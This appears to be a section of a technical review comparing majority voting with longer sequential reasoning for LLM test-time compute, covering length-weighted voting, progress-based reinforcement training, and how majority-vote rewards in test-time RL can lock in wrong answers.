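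Skipping the reasoning raised pass@k by 14 points on AIME 2025, but it changed the majority-vote result by only one problem in each AIME year and not at all on AMC. More of the sample sets contained a correct answer, but majority voting selects that answer only when it is the most common one in the set.

The paper also reports a ninefold reduction in latency on OlympiadBench, where a set of short samples scored 55.8% and one full reasoning response scored 54.1%. Ma and colleagues measure latency by the longest sample in the set, so this result doesn't show that voting used fewer tokens in total. In theorem proving, where a program can check every proof, short samples matched full reasoning with a quarter of the total tokens.

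### Forcing a model to continue

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, compared voting with a single response that they extended by adding "Wait" whenever the model tried to finish. They used three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

On GSM8K, the smallest model normally reasoned for 385 tokens and got 82.2% right. Extending the reasoning to 1,100 tokens raised accuracy to 87.3%, but at 16,000 tokens it fell to about 70%. A vote over several answers with the same total number of tokens reached about 92%.

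The model had to write about 40 times its normal length, and its answers became erratic. After each "Wait", the researchers sampled several final answers from the same reasoning and measured their entropy. On MATH500, the entropy rose from 0.02 at the normal length to 3.0 at 16,000 tokens, the same as for an even spread over 20 different answers.

Ghosal and colleagues go further and call even the early gains an illusion. They base this on a toy model in which answers and reward both follow bell curves, so a wider spread of answers can overlap better with the reward by luck. This is possible, but it doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that the language model used the first few hundred extra tokens to correct mistakes.

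The later decline shows that appending "Wait" is a poor way to use 16,000 tokens on a grade-school problem, not that long reasoning is ineffective in general. L1, which was trained to fill a requested length, almost always did better with one longer response than with a vote over shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens.

### Continuing from an unfinished attempt

The strongest result for sequential reasoning comes from *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025), which tested five open models with at least 20 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. In the sequential method, the model answers, then rereads everything it has written and tries to improve on it, for three, six or nine steps. The method then votes over the answers from all the steps. The parallel method votes over the same number of independent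 samples. Every step and every sample could use up to 4,096 tokens.

The sequential method won 43 of the 45 comparisons, tied one and lost one by half a point. Its average lead was 18.6 points on AIME and 4.5 on GPQA-Diamond. The largest lead was with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 76.7% on AIME 2025 with six steps and 30.0% with six votes.

The 4,096-token limit probably accounts for much of this. Reasoning models often need 10,000 tokens or more for an AIME problem. An independent sample that reaches the limit before finishing gives no valid answer to count in the vote, and eight more samples with the same limit tend to run out too. A sequential attempt can continue from where the last step stopped, so nine steps allow up to 36,864 tokens for one line of reasoning. The Qwen model's scores fit this explanation. On AIME 2024, it scored 43.3%, 40.0% and 40.0% with votes over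 three, six and nine samples, so adding samples did not help. A fairer comparison for six sequential steps would have been a vote over three samples of 8,192 tokens, which has the same total allowance.

Truncation may not fully explain the sequential method's lead. Sharma and Chopra also ran a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on GPQA-Diamond and made both methods use their full budgets, which ranged from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. The sequential method still led by 6.6 to 8.9 points.

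The size of the leads is uncertain, however. For one model on AIME 2024 with six steps, the main results give 66.7%, while a separate comparison of seven voting rules gives at most 56.7%, a difference of three problems for the same setting. Equal output limits also don't count the earlier reasoning that the model rereads at each step. Over six full steps, it rereads 61,440 tokens, 2.5 times as many as it generates, although a server that keeps its cache can avoid reprocessing most of them.

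### When a budget is large enough to split

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, give a theory that can reconcile these results. They developed it for debate, but its parts also describe a vote. The accuracy of one sample with room for g tokens is

β(g) = p · g^κ / (g^κ + g₀^κ)

where p is the accuracy with unlimited room, g₀ is the length at which accuracy reaches half of p, and κ sets how steeply it rises. The curve is S-shaped, like the response curves in the earlier section on shared budgets, and this shape fitted their measurements better than one with diminishing returns from the start.

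The margin of the right answer over the most common wrong one is

δ = β − (1 − β) · c

where c is the share of wrong responses that give that answer. If ρ is the correlation between the samples' errors, n samples are worth only

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1))

independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ. The accuracy of the vote rises with the index δ · √n_eff.

If an operator splits a total of T tokens evenly, then g = T/n. The next table gives the index for the invented values p = 0.8, g₀ = 2,000, κ = 3, c = 0.5 and ρ = 0.2.

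| Total tokens | 1 sample | 3 samples | 9 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.57 | −0.33 | −0.91 |
| 16,000 | 0.70 | 0.94 | −0.01 |
| 64,000 | 0.70 | 1.02 | 1.25 |

With 4,000 tokens, splitting leaves each sample too short to reach an answer. With 64,000, a single response stops improving well before the limit, so the remaining tokens are useful only for more votes. The AIME experiment by Sharma and Chopra resembles the top row, because its samples were too short for the problems. The GSM8K experiment by Ghosal and colleagues resembles the bottom row, with a budget 40 times the normal response length. The formula counts unfinished responses as wrong answers, so it exaggerates the harm from splitting if a program discards unfinished responses.

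In the debate experiments, each agent has to read the others' messages, which uses part of its limited context. Nguyen and colleagues compared debate with self-consistency at 980 combinations of context limit and group size, across five models and four tasks. Self-consistency was at least as accurate in 93% of them, and debate was significantly better in 0.5%. The gap was largest when the context limit was tight.

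A good policy would therefore allocate tokens to length until a response has room to finish, and then to more samples for voting. Agreement among samples can help determine when to switch. Li, Hou and colleagues found in *Adaptive Thinking* that low agreement marks queries that need extended reasoning. They trained a small network to predict agreement from the model's internal representation of the query and set the reasoning budget accordingly. This cut reasoning tokens by 20% to 60% at the same accuracy.

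### Shorter samples of the same question

In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) drew 20 responses to each question and compared the longest, the shortest and a random one. The table gives the average accuracy of each across three contests, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT.

| Model | Longest (%) | Random (%) | Shortest (%) |
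|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron-Super, 49B | 28.9 | 47.7 | 63.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 37.8 | 55.5 | 60.0 |
| QwQ, 32B | 56.7 | 68.9 | 71.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 670B | 58.9 | 78.2 | 83.3 |

Correct responses were still longer on harder questions, averaging 12,000 to 23,000 tokens on the hardest third of the questions and 5,000 to 13,000 on the easiest. But among responses to the same question, an unusually long one is often one where the model went wrong and kept searching.

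The short-m@k method starts k samples in parallel, stops them all when the first m have finished reasoning, and takes a vote among those m. The abandoned samples still use compute. Taking the shortest of 20 Nemotron responses uses about 142,000 tokens, as much as 11 or 12 ordinary responses. Even when the abandoned samples' tokens are counted, a vote among the first three beat a full majority vote at every budget, by about 2 points for QwQ at 80,000 tokens and 4 points for the largest model at 100,000. It can also be faster, by 33% for the distilled 32-billion-parameter model with five samples.

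Parascandolo, Sangineto and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning*, could reproduce only part of this. The first three samples again beat the full vote with QwQ, but the full vote won with the distilled model, and its lead grew with the number of samples. They compared equal numbers of samples, which favours the full vote because it uses more tokens, but Hassid and colleagues had reported that their method won on that measure too. The original code and exact prompts weren't available, so differences in set-up could explain the result.

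Their own method keeps every sample and gives longer ones less weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w₀ + w₁ℓ)))

Here ℓ is the length of the response in standard deviations above the mean. With the starting values w₀ = 0 and w₁ = −1, a response one standard deviation shorter than average gets a weight of 0.73 and a response one standard deviation longer gets 0.27, so one short response can outvote two long ones. Before counting the weighted votes on each question, a program adjusts w₀ and w₁ to predict which responses agree with the plain majority, and it keeps the new values for the next question. The adjustment needs no answer key and almost no compute.

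The mean and standard deviation come from the first question and stay fixed, so the weighting changes with the difficulty of later questions. If a question is much easier, every response is short relative to that mean, all the weights are close to 1, and the result is nearly a plain vote. If it is much harder, a difference of one standard deviation in length can change the weight by a factor of more than two.

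Length weighting raised average accuracy from 57.1% to 58.9% with 16 samples, and from 71.8% to 73.7% with four. On smaller conventional models with ten samples, the reported gain was 5.7 points, which is hard to believe. It includes a jump from 42.5% to 54.2% for one model on MATH, yet Althoubi found that weighted and plain votes almost always chose the same answer. The plain-vote scores in all three comparisons come from other papers, so different samples or a different way of extracting answers may have produced part of the gain. In the one set-up where Parascandolo and colleagues ran the plain vote themselves, length weighting beat it for both models at every number of samples from three to ten.

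Length weighting may help less for models trained to answer briefly. DLER, for example, shortened wrong responses much more than correct ones, so length became a weaker sign of error.

### Training each stretch of reasoning to make progress

Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, try to make long reasoning useful enough to justify the tokens it uses. They split the reasoning into episodes at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and measure how often the model would be right if it had to answer after each episode.

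In a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, accuracy improved steadily during responses with 6 to 10 reasoning episodes but often stalled or fell during those with 41 to 45. For the same compute, stopping the longer responses early and voting over several quick answers was more accurate than letting the reasoning continue. However, the comparison groups responses by length, and a disproportionate share of very long responses were already failing.

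Their training method, Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (MRT), adds a bonus for progress to the usual reward for a correct final answer:

progress = accuracy if stopped after the episode − accuracy if stopped before it

An episode that raises this accuracy from 40% to 60% gets a reward of 0.2, while one that rechecks an already reliable answer gets none. In the reinforcement-learning version, a program cuts a response after a random number of episodes and samples several endings. Half of them answer immediately and half continue reasoning. The update compares their rewards, so it favours further reasoning only where continuing succeeds more often than stopping.

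| Training | DeepScaleR-1.5B, average of five benchmarks (%) | DeepSeek 1.5B, average of five benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 55.0 | 46.0 |
| Length penalty | 50.8 | not tested |
| MRT | 55.9 | 47.1 |

The paper describes MRT's improvement as two to three times GRPO's, but MRT scored about one point higher than GRPO on each model. That lead is close to the 1.1 points gained by rewarding earlier cut-offs in the AnytimeReasoner experiments, which use a similar idea.

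### Voting over a trained model

An operator can train a model and also vote over its samples. Qu and colleagues plotted accuracy against tokens for votes over one to ten samples from the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, before and after MRT training. On AIME 2024, the trained model was about 5 points more accurate on average with the same number of tokens. It matched the original model's accuracy with a fifth of the tokens there, and with about a quarter on MATH500. Most of that saving probably comes from reinforcement learning in general, because Qu and colleagues report only a 1.5-fold advantage for MRT over GRPO.

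Training can also use up some of the benefit that voting would have brought. For example, if a model has a 60% chance of answering each two-choice query correctly, a majority vote over five samples is right 68.3% of the time. If training then makes the model always give whichever answer won one such vote, a single response is right on 68.3% of these queries, for a fifth of the compute. But all later samples agree, so further votes add nothing, and pass@5 falls from 99% to 68.3%. The original model could still have reached 90% with a vote over about 40 samples.

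Real training is less extreme, and in the *DeepSeekMath* experiments it improved majority votes but not pass@K. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work on how such training raises a model's confidence and lowers the diversity of its answers. A trained model's voting curve should therefore start higher and be flatter than the untrained model's, and the two curves can cross at large budgets. Comparing only single responses, or only large votes, would miss the crossing.

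### Majority votes as a training reward

Some methods deliberately train the gain from voting into the model. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) samples a group of responses to a question without a known answer and rewards those that match the most common answer. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports TTRL results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH500. A vote of 64 samples scored 66.4% before training and 85.2% afterwards, and a single response from the trained model was more accurate than the original model's vote of 64.

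If training only taught the model to repeat its own majority answers, it could not have become more accurate than the original majority vote. Wilson and colleagues attribute the extra gain to the effect that questions in a batch have on one another. Every question changes the same parameters, and at ordinary batch sizes a question's own reward causes less than 1% of the change in its answers. In one batch for a 4-billion-parameter model, the majority was wrong on 76 questions. The update still made the correct answer more likely on 82% of them, because the effect of the other questions outweighed that of the false label.

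This works as long as the false labels push the update in unrelated directions. Quadrupling the number of questions then quadruples the useful signal, which the questions share, but only doubles the noise. The researchers tested this by corrupting true labels. Flipping 30% of them at random left the update's direction intact and, by their formula, shrank the update to 40% of its original size. Flipping the same share by a rule based on response length ruined the direction.

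Across five models, majority labels and true labels gave updates in the same direction, within measurement error. The comparison leaves out questions whose sampled responses were all right or all wrong (92 of 256 in the main batch), because true labels give no update there. When every response is wrong, a majority reward still reinforces one of the wrong answers, so the comparison omits some of the cases where voting does the most harm. Training on true labels led to better majority-vote accuracy on new questions than training on majority labels.

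### How a wrong majority becomes fixed

The danger grows when training returns to the same questions. Hwang and colleagues studied this on multiple-choice questions, where each answer is a single token. Suppose eight samples give 4, 3 and 1 votes to answers A, B and C. With f as the leader's share of the votes, the update to each answer's score is proportional to

(its share of the votes) · (1 − f) for the leader

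−(its share of the votes) · f for the others

so A gains 0.25, B loses 0.19 and C loses 0.06. A is then more likely to win the next vote, which raises it again. Once an answer passed 95% probability, it had effectively won. Of 1,792 such cases in runs that continued for 300 steps, none reversed.

When two answers start close together, chance in the first few votes largely settles the outcome. If each answer's score moved independently, the runner-up would win with a probability of about

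1 − Φ(gap / (σ√η))

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, gap is the initial difference between the two scores, η is the step size and σ measures the noise in the votes. In one simulated case, the runner-up won 30% of the time. Reducing the step size to a quarter would double the ratio in the formula and lower that to about 15%. This protects the answer that starts in front, whether or not it is correct.

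In a real network, lowering the score of a trailing answer also changes the scores of the two leading answers, and it can lower one more than the other. Hwang and colleagues measured these effects before training and used them to simulate how the answers would compete. The simulation was better than a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes at predicting which answer the network would settle on for each question, including when 64 questions shared the same parameters.

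The two studies describe different conditions. Wilson and colleagues measured updates from large, varied batches, where unrelated errors cancel out. They expect majority rewards to fail when many questions share a misconception, or when training revisits a question until its errors accumulate. An operator who trains repeatedly on a small set of unlabelled questions faces the second problem, and if the majority answer to a question is wrong at the start, it will probably stay wrong.
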